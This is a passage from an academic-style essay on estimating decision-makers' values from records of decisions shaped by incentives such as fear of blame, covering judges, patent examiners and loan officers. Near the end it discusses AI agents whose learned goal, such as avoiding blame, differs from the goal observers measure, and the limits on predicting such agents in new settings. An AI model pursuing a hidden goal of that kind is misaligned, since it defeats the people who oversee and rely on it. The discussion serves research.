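The comparison also includes only judges who kept their jobs. If half of 200 judges raised their denial rates for reasons unrelated to the firings, and 70 of the other 100 then left, 100 of the remaining 130 would have raised their rates. That is 77%, about the share TRAC found, even though the threat of dismissal changed no one's decisions in this example. Real departures were surely less selective, but the administration targeted judges with high grant rates.

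TRAC publishes each judge's denial rate year by year, so researchers could make a better comparison by measuring the change from 2024 to 2026, which would exclude most of the earlier decline. They could also compare courts that lost many judges with courts that lost few. New federal rules generally apply to both, but judges probably fear more for their jobs where colleagues have just lost theirs. Researchers would still need to check that the cases had not changed differently in the two groups of courts.

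None of this would provide a cost ratio. An asylum log does not show whether rejected claims were true or what happened to people after deportation, whereas a bail log at least shows whether released defendants came to court. A higher denial rate could reflect a stricter threshold, more doubt about asylum seekers' evidence or weaker claims. The administration would add that the earlier grants were the distorted ones. EOIR (2026), a summary of the year by the office that runs the courts, describes the office's new judges as committed to deciding cases fairly and according to the law.

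### Patent examiners with less time

Unlike fear, which affects what a decision-maker stands to lose, a shortage of time affects what they can find out. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for artificial intelligence applications and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for simple tools.

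An examiner with too little time has a reason to approve an application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant it unless they can set out grounds for rejection. Finding those grounds means searching earlier patents and publications. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long, because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents.

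Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications the patent office finished between 2002 and 2012. Since applications reach examiners almost at random, promotion should not bring easier cases. After accounting for years of experience, they found that examiners' grant rates rose by up to 9 to 19 percentage points as the time allotted for each application fell by half. Examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness. If all examiners had as much time as those at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points.

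These figures come from the working paper, which Frakes and Wasserman published in a revised form in 2017.

Suppose 40 of every 100 applications do not deserve a patent. With enough time, an examiner finds grounds to reject 35 of them and grants 65 patents. After promotion, the examiner finds grounds to reject only 23 and grants 77. The examiner's values and the personal consequences of each decision have not changed, but a researcher who assumed that the examiner's accuracy had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that the examiner now worries less about bad patents.

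Promotion can change more than the time examiners have. Those at the highest grades can sign off on their own work, so they face less scrutiny as well as tighter time limits. But earlier promotions reduce time without changing who checks the work, which helps to separate the two effects. Frakes and Wasserman found no change in how examiners earned bonuses or credit for completed work. Examiners also do not seem to become more generous simply with age. Some of the analyses suggest that experience alone makes them grant fewer patents, but that grant rates jump when they are promoted.

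Later evidence suggests that the extra patents involved more mistakes than usual. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the same two researchers checked patents against later challenges in the United States and parallel applications abroad, and both checks supported this conclusion. Foreign offices are a useful benchmark because their examiners assess the same invention under different time limits, although they also apply somewhat different law.

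Whether time pressure leads to more approvals or more refusals depends on who has the burden of proof. Hurried patent examiners approve more applications because the office has to find a reason to refuse. Asylum seekers have to prove their own claims, so a judge without time to explore the evidence may be more likely to refuse.

### Comparing the evidence

The five cases differ in how plausible it is that values stayed fixed and in how close they come to showing decisions made without the incentive.

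| Case | Did values stay fixed? | Nearest thing to a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Judges facing election | Probably, since decisions changed back | Decisions soon after the election |
| Kentucky judges | Plausibly, but some may have deferred to the legislature | An upper limit on judges' own cost ratio, if cover explains the change |
| Tennis umpires | Plausibly, but they may have learned from corrections | Calls made before players could challenge |
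| Immigration judges | Unknown, because the law and perhaps the cases changed too | None |
| Patent examiners | Probably, at promotions that changed only the time limit | Decisions at the lowest grades, with the most time |

The elections give the best evidence that incentives changed while values did not, because the pressure came and went on a schedule that judges did not choose. In Kentucky the incentive remained, so the argument depends on the sudden change and on the lack of change in high-risk cases. The patent evidence is nearly as convincing about values, but it concerns accuracy, which shows that a change in decisions after a change in working conditions need not involve blame.

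The asylum figures show only that the weights a researcher might infer from the decisions are unstable. A model fitted to the 130 judges' cases from 2021 would predict far too many grants in 2026, and the totals can't be used to work out how much of the error comes from fear. The tennis evidence is better because the correct answers are known and the calls shifted in a particular direction. But the weights attached to that shift went from 100% to 37% and then to no estimate, so the size of the change in preferences is still unknown.

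No case provides a baseline free of incentives. Judges who have just won an election still face press coverage, and umpires' calls were replayed on television before they could be challenged. Even the least hurried patent examiners had limited hours and a senior colleague checking their work. Each baseline removes or weakens one pressure and leaves the others in place, so extrapolating to zero incentives would still require the assumptions discussed earlier. The patent office data come closest to supporting that extrapolation, because the office's pay scale creates seven different time limits for the same kind of work, while most of the other studies compare only two conditions.

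An implied cost ratio therefore needs a date and a description of the pressures at the time. Suppose a judge applies a ratio of 9 to 1 before a November election and 6 to 1 afterwards. The judge would jail a defendant with a 12% risk in October but release one with the same risk in December. A researcher who combined the two months without noting the election would see the judge treat identical defendants differently, and might attribute the difference to chance.

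## Asking and testing decision-makers directly

The judge whose decisions imply a ratio of 9 to 1 might have values of 4 to 1 and fear blame worth 5, or might have values of 9 to 1 and fear no blame. A reliable outside estimate of either part would give the other by subtraction, but any error in the estimate would carry over to the other part. If the judge claims a ratio of 4 to 1 but really has values of 6 to 1, the blame will look 2 units larger than it is.

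Elections and new laws never remove every pressure, so researchers have also looked for outside estimates in experiments, hypothetical cases and interviews.

### Loan officers under three pay schemes

For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited more than 200 loan officers from Indian banks and paid them to judge real loan applications. The typical officer had ten years of experience. The 676 applications came from small businesses that had asked a large lender for unsecured loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid.

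In each session an officer judged six applications. Borrowers had repaid four of the loans and defaulted on one, and the lender had refused the sixth application. The officers did not know this mix. They could take part in up to 15 sessions, and the researchers chose the pay scheme for each session at random.

An officer who cared only about money would approve a loan when approval had the higher expected pay. Let p be the chance of default, and let w_P, w_D and w_R be the pay for approving a loan that is repaid, approving one that defaults, and refusing. The officer approves when

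p < (w_P − w_R) / (w_P − w_D).

For each scheme, the table shows this threshold and what the officers did. It does not account for a minimum on officers' total pay, which reduced the penalty in most sessions.

| | Baseline | Penalty for defaults | Volume bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a loan that is repaid | Rs 20 | Rs 50 | Rs 20 |
| Pay for approving a loan that defaults | 0 | −Rs 100 | Rs 20 |
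| Pay for refusing | Rs 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval pays best when default risk is below | 50% | 33% | any level |
| Share of all applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Share of defaulting loans approved | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Average profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

After adjusting for differences between sessions, Cole and colleagues found that the penalty lowered total approvals by at most 3.6 percentage points. It reduced approvals of defaulting loans by 6 to 11 points, although chance could explain the smaller figure. Profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, or about 3% of a typical loan. The volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 points.

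The penalty also made officers work harder. They opened about 0.4 more sections of each file, from an average of about five, and bought more information when extra sections cost them Rs 3 each. The extra purchases disappeared when officers had to wait three months for their pay. The penalty lowered the threshold, but officers also seem to have become more accurate, since they approved nearly as many good loans as before and fewer bad ones.

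Officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told officers that staff would not review the ratings. Ratings were up to 0.16 standard deviations higher under the volume bonus, and Cole and colleagues conclude that incentives distort how officers perceive risk. But in a stricter comparison that adjusts for the officer and the application, the difference falls to about 0.02 or less, while the bonus still raises approvals by 7.9 points. The bonus therefore seems to have changed officers' thresholds much more than their beliefs. This kind of conclusion is hard to reach from a bail log, because judges do not record their own estimates of risk.

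Under the volume bonus, each refusal cost an officer Rs 20, about ten minutes' wages, and earned nothing. Officers still refused 16% of applications, so they must have applied some standard of their own. They may have disliked bad lending or wanted to look competent. Cole and colleagues find signs of the second motive, since younger officers and those from private banks, who probably had more to gain from a good reputation, put in more effort.

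None of the three schemes paid the same for every answer. A flat fee would have shown the officers' own standards more accurately, though they would still have been concerned about their reputations.

### Measuring choices before adding pressure

Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, first recorded what people chose alone and then what they chose under social influence. The participants, 174 students in Germany, chose between two paintings at a time and between possible answers to knowledge questions. Each student made 50 choices of each kind alone. For ten more choices, the student could see what five others had chosen when alone.

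The researchers predicted each choice from related ones rather than asking anyone the same question twice, because people might repeat an answer just to be consistent. A student who prefers painting B to C, and C to A, probably prefers B to A. Students also marked the strength of each preference on a scale, so the researchers could predict how strongly the student would prefer B to A.

Some students knew that an evaluator would see the group's choices and pick one person to receive an extra €10. Others knew that the evaluator would pick someone to lose €10. A third set of students had no evaluator.

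In the model that Dvorak and Fischbacher fitted, the odds of choosing A over B are

exp[λ(v_A − v_B)] × (s_A / s_B)^f.

Here v is the strength of the student's own preference, and s is the share of people the student expects to choose each option. The numbers λ and f measure how much v and s count, respectively. Without an evaluator, f was 1.22 for paintings and 2.61 for questions. If a student expected three quarters of people to choose A, that expectation multiplied the odds of choosing A by about 3.8 for paintings (3 to the power 1.22) and by about 18 for questions.

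With paintings, the threat of a loss made students follow the majority more, and the chance of a reward made them follow it less. Neither had any effect with questions, which had correct answers, so students already had a good reason to treat other people's answers as evidence. A judge who moves towards colleagues' decisions may likewise be learning from them. Any further change caused by being evaluated is better evidence of an incentive.

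A court could adapt this design. Judges would decide a set of invented cases in private, then a comparable set knowing that a reporter would see their answers. Each case would state the defendant's risk of missing court, so that errors in judging risk would not distort the results. If a judge began detaining defendants at a 20% risk in private but at a 10% risk with the reporter, the implied ratios would be 4 and 9, and the difference of 5 would measure the effect of blame. However, a judge who has worked under scrutiny for years might keep the same habits in private.

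### Judges on paper and in court

Hypothetical cases are useful here only if judges treat them like real ones. To test this, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, gave 18 San Diego judges eight invented robbery cases each and asked how much bail they would set. Observers also recorded 106 real cases before five of the same judges.

| | Invented cases | Real hearings |
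|---|---|---|
| Defendant's local ties | strongest effect | no separate effect |
| Criminal record | some effect | no separate effect |
| Prosecutor's recommendation | some effect | by far the strongest effect |
| Defence lawyer's recommendation | no clear effect | some effect |
| Average bail | $2,279 | $2,162 (excluding murders) |

In invented cases, judges set bail about $1,100 higher for an unemployed newcomer than for someone with a job and family in the area. In real cases, a defendant's local ties or record did not help to predict bail once the researchers knew the lawyers' recommendations. Average bail was nearly the same in the invented and real cases, so a researcher who compared only averages would have thought that the invented cases showed how judges set bail in court.

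Ebbesen and Konecni suggest that some judges wanted to look unbiased to the student who gave them the cases, and so paid more attention to local ties than usual. Judges in a hurry might also adopt the prosecutor's figure to save time, and judges who fear criticism might adopt it to share the blame. The comparison does not show how much each factor contributed.

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found similar behaviour in two other courts and called it "passing the buck". A simple rule based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided predicted bail decisions better than a model of due process. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the case's characteristics, so judges probably were not using them to summarise the facts. This makes it more likely that judges were saving time or avoiding blame, but does not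 show which.

Judges may also misdescribe their decisions without meaning to. In *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985) reviewed evidence on bail, sentencing and plea bargaining. They concluded that the policies guiding decision-makers differ from the ones they believe they follow, and are often simple.

Surveys about risk scores give another reason for caution. In a national survey cited by the sociologist Esthappan, 79% of judges said they always or often followed the scores' recommendations. Yet in Kentucky, judges granted lenient bail to only about 46% of the defendants for whom the 2011 law recommended it. The survey covered other judges and other scoring tools, so the difference does not measure how much judges exaggerate.

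Answers to hypothetical cases are also noisy. More than 80 English magistrates considered 27 invented cases plus copies of seven of them with only the name changed, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*. Only a third gave the same answer to both versions for all seven pairs, although the magistrates were highly confident. Individual answers were more consistent than that figure may suggest. If every magistrate had the same chance of repeating an answer, independently for each pair, that chance would be about 85%, since 0.85 to the power 7 is roughly a third. Researchers can reduce this noise by using more cases, but that will not help if judges answer in a way that makes them look good.

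None of these studies asked judges how many needless detentions they would accept to prevent one missed court date. Their results are about which facts influenced judges, and provide no threshold to compare with the one in the log.

### What judges say about their reasons

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts, or 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. Several described a fear of blame. One, whom Esthappan calls Jones, said the worst nightmare was releasing someone on low bail who then hurt somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might appear in it the next day.

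Esthappan found no comparable scrutiny of judges who detained low-risk defendants. This supports the earlier assumption that judges are blamed mostly for bad releases.

One judge, called Hall in the study, admitted using a risk score to defend a release that a victim opposed, saying "sometimes we'll use it as a justification". Another, Brown, went straight to the score when there was no time to read the file. Judges also overrode scores they thought were wrong. Esthappan watched one judge detain a defendant with a low score because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

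A log would not show that Hall and Brown follow scores for different reasons, so the interviews help explain the Kentucky results, where recommendations changed decisions without giving most judges new information. Hall's account supports the theory that judges use recommendations as cover, and it is fairly credible because judges have little to gain from admitting that they use a score as an excuse. Another judge in the study claimed not to care what the public thought of the decisions. That claim is easier to doubt because we would expect a judge to say it.

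The interviews do not show how often judges seek protection from blame or how much this changes their thresholds, and Esthappan acknowledges that they do not systematically measure effects on release. Practices also vary between courts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 23 criminal judges and other officials in one state, where judges routinely ignored a sentencing risk tool. Some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it, so it could hardly have protected them from blame.

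Collecting statements and decisions from the same judges would be more informative. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) combined sentencing data from Virginia with research on judges' attitudes to risk assessment tools, and asked why decision-makers so often fail to use them consistently.

### When choices and reasons conflict

When a person's choices and stated reasons point to different values, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give priority to the reasons in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. They argue that when people base a choice on their values, those values should appear in their explanation.

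Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating people's values from their choices, their explanations or both, using a survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. A choice and its explanation can suggest different values, for example when someone gives points to a policy that researchers associate with sustainability but mentions only saving money. Methods that addressed such conflicts agreed better with human evaluators' judgments of what participants valued.

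They also propose asking participants about the conflicts, starting with the people whose choices and explanations differ most. If a language model has misread an explanation, the participant can correct it. If the conflict is real, the participant can change the choice or explain it further. In a simulation that used existing annotations in place of live answers, this way of choosing whom to ask worked about as well as standard methods. The researchers have not shown how people would respond to real questions.

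Giving reasons priority over decisions would be riskier in a court. The Dutch participants had little to fear from explaining their choices, but a judge's written reasons may later have to satisfy an appeal court or a newspaper. A judge who detains someone out of fear will probably write "flight risk". Trusting the reasons over the decisions is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

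The follow-up questions are more promising. Suppose a judge claims a ratio of 4 to 1, but the log implies 9 to 1. These ratios lead to different decisions only for defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20%, so an interviewer could go through a few of those cases and ask how likely the judge had thought each defendant was to miss court, and whether the judge would have released the same person if nobody could find out who had made the decision. The first answer would help identify mistaken beliefs, and the second, fear of blame.

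### How much to trust cheap answers

Judges can say what they like in an interview because their answers don't determine whether anyone is jailed or released. *On getting inside the judge's mind* (Dhami and Belton, 2017) describes a related objection, that research on judges lacks validity if it does not use real cases. The San Diego results show that this concern is serious.

The Indian loan officers took more care when mistakes cost them money, but the payments also determined how much each mistake mattered to them. A researcher can pay judges for accurate predictions to learn what they believe, but paying them for "correct" decisions would replace their values with the researcher's. Dvorak and Fischbacher gave their students a postcard of a painting they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose honestly without anyone having to define a right answer. A court could do something similar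 by telling judges that their anonymous answers will help set its bail guidelines. The answers would then matter to defendants without exposing any individual judge to blame.

Institutions can influence even anonymous answers. A judge who has heard for years that a bad release is the worst possible mistake may sincerely believe it. The belief is then one of the judge's own values, even if it began as fear. It could still conflict with the mandate, and private questioning would not reveal the conflict.

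Combining several imperfect sources reduces their independent errors but not an error they all share. Suppose a researcher estimates a judge's own ratio from private hypothetical cases, an interview and a change in press coverage. If each estimate has an independent error of about 1.5, the average of the three has an error of about 0.9. But if all three are also too high by 2 because the judge has come to think as the court does, the average will still be too high by 2. Agreement among the sources would then make the researcher more confident in a wrong answer.

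Knowing the direction of each error also helps. If fear of blame raises the ratio in the log to 9, and a wish to appear fair lowers the judge's stated ratio to 4, the judge's own ratio is between 4 and 9. But if the judge wants to look tough, the stated ratio may also be too high, and the judge's own ratio may then be below both.

An election can help check a judge's private answers. Suppose the judge's decisions imply a ratio of 9 to 1 before the vote and 6 to 1 afterwards, but the private answers imply 4 to 1 both times. The private answers then appear to be free of the pressure the election adds, though they could still contain a constant error. If the private ratio also falls after the vote, some of the same pressure probably affected both the private answers and the real decisions.

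## What models trained on human decisions learn

Researchers can question a judge in private, but a model trained on court records has only the log to learn from. Suppose every judge in a court has values of 4 to 1 and fears blame worth 5, so they all detain anyone whose risk they put above 10%. A developer who wants to build a model to advise these judges could use the log in three ways:

- Train the model to predict what the judges would decide, and recommend that decision.
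- Infer the reward that the judges' decisions seem to maximise, and recommend whatever maximises it.
- Train the model to predict who will miss court, and apply a cost ratio that the court has chosen separately.

To see how these differ, suppose the judges estimate most risks correctly but misjudge two kinds of defendant, B and C:

| Defendant | True risk | Judges' estimate | Predict the decision | Maximise the inferred reward (9 to 1) | Predict the outcome, apply 4 to 1 |
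|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | detain | detain | release |
| B | 30% | 8% | release | detain | detain |
| C | 6% | 15% | detain | release | release |

The first model copies the judges' fear and their mistakes. The second corrects the mistakes if it predicts risk better than the judges do, but its reward function still includes the blame. Rawat and Rust point out that inferring a reward requires assuming the decisions were the best available, while imitation does not.

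In the third model, fear can affect the weights if the court bases them on its judges' past decisions, but not if the court chooses them independently. Either way, the judges detain everyone like A and C, so the log has no outcomes for these defendants, and the developer has to estimate their risks using the corrections for missing outcomes.

### The predicted judge

A model that imitates judges can make better decisions than they do. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm on their New York data to predict whether judges would release each defendant, using no information about who missed court. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and simulated detaining those with the highest predicted chance of detention.

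The second most lenient fifth of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9% by raising the detention rate 6.6 percentage points. The "predicted judge" achieved the same reduction with a rise of 4.7 points, and a 13.4% reduction with a rise of 6.6 points. These gains are about half the gains from ranking defendants by their predicted risk of missing court. The figures are also from the 2017 working paper.

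The real judges had more information than the algorithm because they also saw defendants in court. If that extra information had been useful on balance, leaving it out should have made the decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

The predicted judge combines the decisions of many people, so its success could have come from averaging their opinions. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the actual judges. The predicted judge did better than real judges in the national data too.

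However, the comparison counts only missed court dates. If a judge becomes stricter when a reporter is in the courtroom, the log does not record the reason, and the extra strictness does not help identify who will miss court. The judge's reaction to that incentive would look like noise in this analysis.

### Noise and shared pressure

Imitation removes errors that vary from case to case, but not a pressure that affects all the judges the same way. Suppose the fearful judges hear 300 defendants of each of three kinds, with true risks of 6%, 14% and 22%. In each case, the judge's estimate is equally likely to be 5 percentage points too low, exactly right or 5 points too high. A model then learns the most common decision for each kind.

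| True risk | Defendants whom judges detain | What the model recommends | What the judges' own values recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100 of 300 | release | release |
| 14% | 200 of 300 | detain | release |
| 22% | 300 of 300 | detain | detain |

The model makes exactly the decisions that the judges would make if they estimated every risk correctly but still feared blame. Under the judges' own values, each missed court date counts as a loss of 4 and each needless detention as a loss of 1. The judges' decisions have an expected loss of 604. The model reduces this to 564, but a rule that used correct risk estimates and ignored blame would reduce it to 474.

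For the middle group, the model does worse than the judges because it detains every defendant. The judges' errors sometimes led them to release these defendants, which was the right decision by the judges' own values.

More data makes this pattern more certain. With nine cases of each kind, the model would have a 14% chance of wrongly learning to detain the safest group and an 86% chance of learning to detain the middle group. With 99 cases of each kind, the chance falls below 0.1% for the safest group and rises above 99.9% for the middle group.

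A pressure that only a few judges feel can disappear just as noise does. If one judge in five feared blame and every judge estimated risk accurately, 80% of defendants with a 14% risk would go free, and the model would learn to release them.

In the example, the judges' chances of detaining the three groups are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so ranking defendants by these chances puts them in the correct order of risk, despite the fear. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the predicted judge with real judges at equal detention rates, which tests this kind of ranking but not whether judges detain too many people.

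### How drivers choose routes

Inferring a reward from behaviour is easier to justify when people's decisions mainly affect themselves. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning is a model of travellers' route preferences. Google researchers trained it on 110 million trips by people using Google Maps navigation (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023).

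The model gives each stretch of road a reward, which is usually negative and so acts as a penalty. Training adjusts the rewards so that the routes people took score well compared with other routes between the same places. Google Maps can then search for the route with the highest total reward. Only the destination changes between trips, so the model can use the same rewards for any journey.

Google's previous system combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Its suggestions exactly matched 42.8% of drivers' routes. The new model's matched 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. For motorcycles and other two-wheeled vehicles, the increase was 24%.

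These figures show that the model predicts behaviour better, but not that each learned reward represents a preference. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, England. The map data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers regularly used the road because the gate was almost never closed, and the new model learned to give that stretch a large positive reward. The reward corrects an error in the map and presumably does not reflect a liking for that stretch of road. Similarly, when a judge overestimates risk, the ratio implied by the judge's decisions reflects that mistaken belief.

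The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that do not match travellers' true preferences, even though they removed many poor-quality trips. Some travellers probably took a route because the navigation app suggested it, so their trips would partly reflect the old system's penalties. Bail logs have a similar problem when judges follow a recommendation in order to avoid blame.

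Drivers' choices are better evidence of their values than judges' decisions are. A driver who picks a slow road loses their own time and can try another road the next day. When a judge orders a needless detention, the defendant bears the harm, and the judge never learns whether the defendant would have come to court. The consequences for the judge come from elsewhere, such as press coverage, and may have little to do with how the decision affects the defendant.

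This difference is smaller for people who drive for work. A courier paid by the delivery may speed through streets they would avoid on a day off. Even a driver with no employer may ignore the noise that traffic causes residents. The model may then describe the driver's preferences correctly, but a city could not use them to decide how much traffic a street should have.

### When to apply the weights

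A developer who predicts outcomes and chooses the weights separately has to decide when to apply the weights. Developers often apply them during training. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer makes the penalty for errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as large. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make a model worse even by the weighted measure it was trained on.

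One explanation for the problem is that training affects both which features of an X-ray the model learns to recognise and how it uses those features to reach an answer. The weights help the model use the features but can interfere with learning them.

A standard training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The model minimises this penalty by reporting the true probability of pneumonia, q. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best output is instead

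99q / (99q + 1 − q).

Giving pneumonia cases 99 times as much weight as other cases in training turns a 1% chance of pneumonia into an output of 50%, a 10% chance into about 92%, and a 50% chance into 99%. These outputs lead to the right decisions, because if missing a case is 99 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 1%. But patients with risks of 10% and 50% get nearly the same output, so training does little to improve the model's ability to tell them apart. In the extreme case, where only pneumonia cases count, the best output is 100% for everyone, and the model can reach it without learning anything from the X-rays.

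Autor and colleagues compared this approach with training a model without weights and then adjusting its probabilities with the formula above. They tested both on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In each test, they gave one category 99 times the weight of the others and trained each version five times. The table shows the average weighted loss on new images, where lower is better.

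| Category with extra weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The final classifications improved less, because a better probability often leads to the same decision. When each correct answer counted according to its weight, the average score rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lungs, but did not change for enlarged hearts or infiltration.

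The weights still have to be applied at some stage, since a model trained without them and never adjusted did significantly worse than one trained with them. Autor and colleagues also think weighted training could work better on problems where the early stages of learning are very easy. They tested the approach only on classification, not on sequences of decisions.

Applying the weights afterwards also makes them easier to correct if they turn out to contain an incentive. Suppose a court starts with a ratio of 9 to 1 and later discovers that 5 of the 9 came from fear of blame. It can raise its threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 and keep the same risk predictions. If the developer had used the ratio in training, the court could reverse the formula to recover a probability, but it could not recover distinctions that the model never learned. Changing the ratio is hardest in a model that imitates decisions,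 because its training data combines the judges' weights with their estimates of risk.

### Moving a model to a new setting

Suppose the court bars reporters, so its judges no longer fear blame. A model that imitates their old decisions will still detain defendants with a 15% risk, since nothing in its inputs has changed. A model that maximises the inferred reward will do the same if that reward counts blame as part of the harm of a missed court date. A model that predicts outcomes will keep whatever threshold the court chose. It may become more accurate, because judges will start to release people with risks between 10% and 20%, and the log will record whether those people return to court.

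An inferred reward can be more useful than imitation when conditions change, as long as it separates what people want from the circumstances in which they acted. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which was very high and had varied little. Past purchases alone could not show the effects of a lower tax, so economists estimated buyers' preferences and used them to simulate those effects.

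Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learned from demonstrations and researchers then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely. One trained with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to separate the reward from the way the robot's body moves, developed a new way of crawling. The researchers could see whether the robot moved, but a court has no such direct test of whether an inferred reward matches its judges' values.

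Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI agent in a setting where nobody has watched it. They assume that the agent tries to maximise a score the observer can see, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. The observer still does not know what the agent believes about cause and effect, and several sets of beliefs could fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different decisions in the new setting. The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative would be better under every one of these sets of beliefs.

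Suppose the results are either good or bad, and the new setting fixes some condition z that used to vary. In the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice without any information about individual cases, the observer can rule out decision B in favour of decision A if

P_A(z and good) + P_B(z and bad) > 1.

The first term is the share of cases in which z would hold and the result would be good if the agent always chose A in the original setting. The second is the share in which z would hold and the result would be bad if the agent always chose B. The observations don't show what would have happened under z in the remaining cases, so the test assumes that A would have led to bad results in those cases and B to good ones.

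In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The sum is 0.6 with one treatment as A and 0.2 with the other as A. Both are below 1, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

We can apply Bellot and colleagues' result to removing an incentive, a case they do not discuss. Suppose an AI agent makes bail decisions for defendants with identical records, and z means that no reporters are present. If reporters were absent from 30% of the original cases, each term is at most 0.3 and their sum is at most 0.6. The observer therefore can't rule out either release or detention, however many decisions they have seen.

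Suppose reporters were absent from 80% of the original cases, and that in those cases release would have a good result 90% of the time and detention would have a bad one 80% of the time. Multiplying each rate by 0.8 gives 0.72 for release and 0.64 for detention. These sum to 1.36, and because the sum exceeds 1, the observer can rule out detention once the court bars reporters. If the agent's decision does not affect whether reporters attend, the sum can exceed 1 only if reporters were absent from more than half of the original cases.

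Looking at what the agent did when no reporters came is not enough, because reporters may stay away when a case is dull, and dull cases may have better results for other reasons. The agent could believe that the absence of reporters caused the better results, or that the type of case did. These beliefs predict different results when the court keeps reporters out of a notorious case.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows some condition will change, but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Telling an AI agent only that "press coverage will be different" would therefore make its decisions unpredictable from past behaviour alone. The observer can predict more by watching the agent in several settings, or by learning which causes the agent takes into account.

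An agent's behaviour is harder to predict if it has learned to pursue a different goal from the one the observer measures. For example, a court may measure missed court dates and needless detentions, while an agent trained on fearful judges' decisions has learned to avoid blame. If observers know nothing about how the two goals are related, they can't use past behaviour to predict anything about the new setting. If the goals usually agree, they can predict some behaviour, though with more uncertainty. These are worst-case limits, so an agent may behave quite predictably even when an observer can't prove that it will.

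### Paid raters

Developers also train language models on decisions that people are paid to make. Commonly, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that raters prefer. Raters may care about getting paid and keeping their jobs as well as about which answer is better.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses rating as a contract between a company and a rater. Careful work takes effort, and the company cannot directly see how careful the rater was. Raters can legitimately disagree, so there is often no correct answer to check against. The company can learn little about any one rater's work from the trained model's performance, because it depends on many raters and the company sees it only later.

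One way to monitor raters is to include "golden questions", whose answers the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes raters' effort in two ways. In one, a rater either answers at random or works with full commitment. In the other, effort varies continuously. If r₁ and r₂ are the true qualities of the two answers, the chance that the rater prefers the first can be written as

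1 / (1 + exp[−θ(r₁ − r₂)]),

where θ is 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who answers at random. If the first answer is better by 2 units, an ideal rater picks it 88% of the time, and a rater with a θ of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time.

In both versions, low effort adds noise, but the better answer still gets most of the votes unless everyone answers at random. A shared incentive could instead push raters toward the same wrong answer. For example, raters who believe their supervisors like long answers may pick the longer one to be safe. Adding raters would then give the developer more evidence for the wrong preference. Golden questions would reveal this only if some of the known answers favoured a short response. If the supervisors wrote the known answers and did prefer long responses, the raters would pass.

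Pay can change people's judgments. A bonus for each approval led the Indian loan officers to approve more applications. A model trained to imitate those decisions would have more approvals to copy, though the experiment did not include training one.

Language models also work as raters, and the wording of their instructions can change the labels they produce. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6 Luna on texts that did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct label was "cannot determine". One question was about a person's occupation. The researchers added a single sentence to the instructions and measured how often the model gave an occupation that the text did not support:

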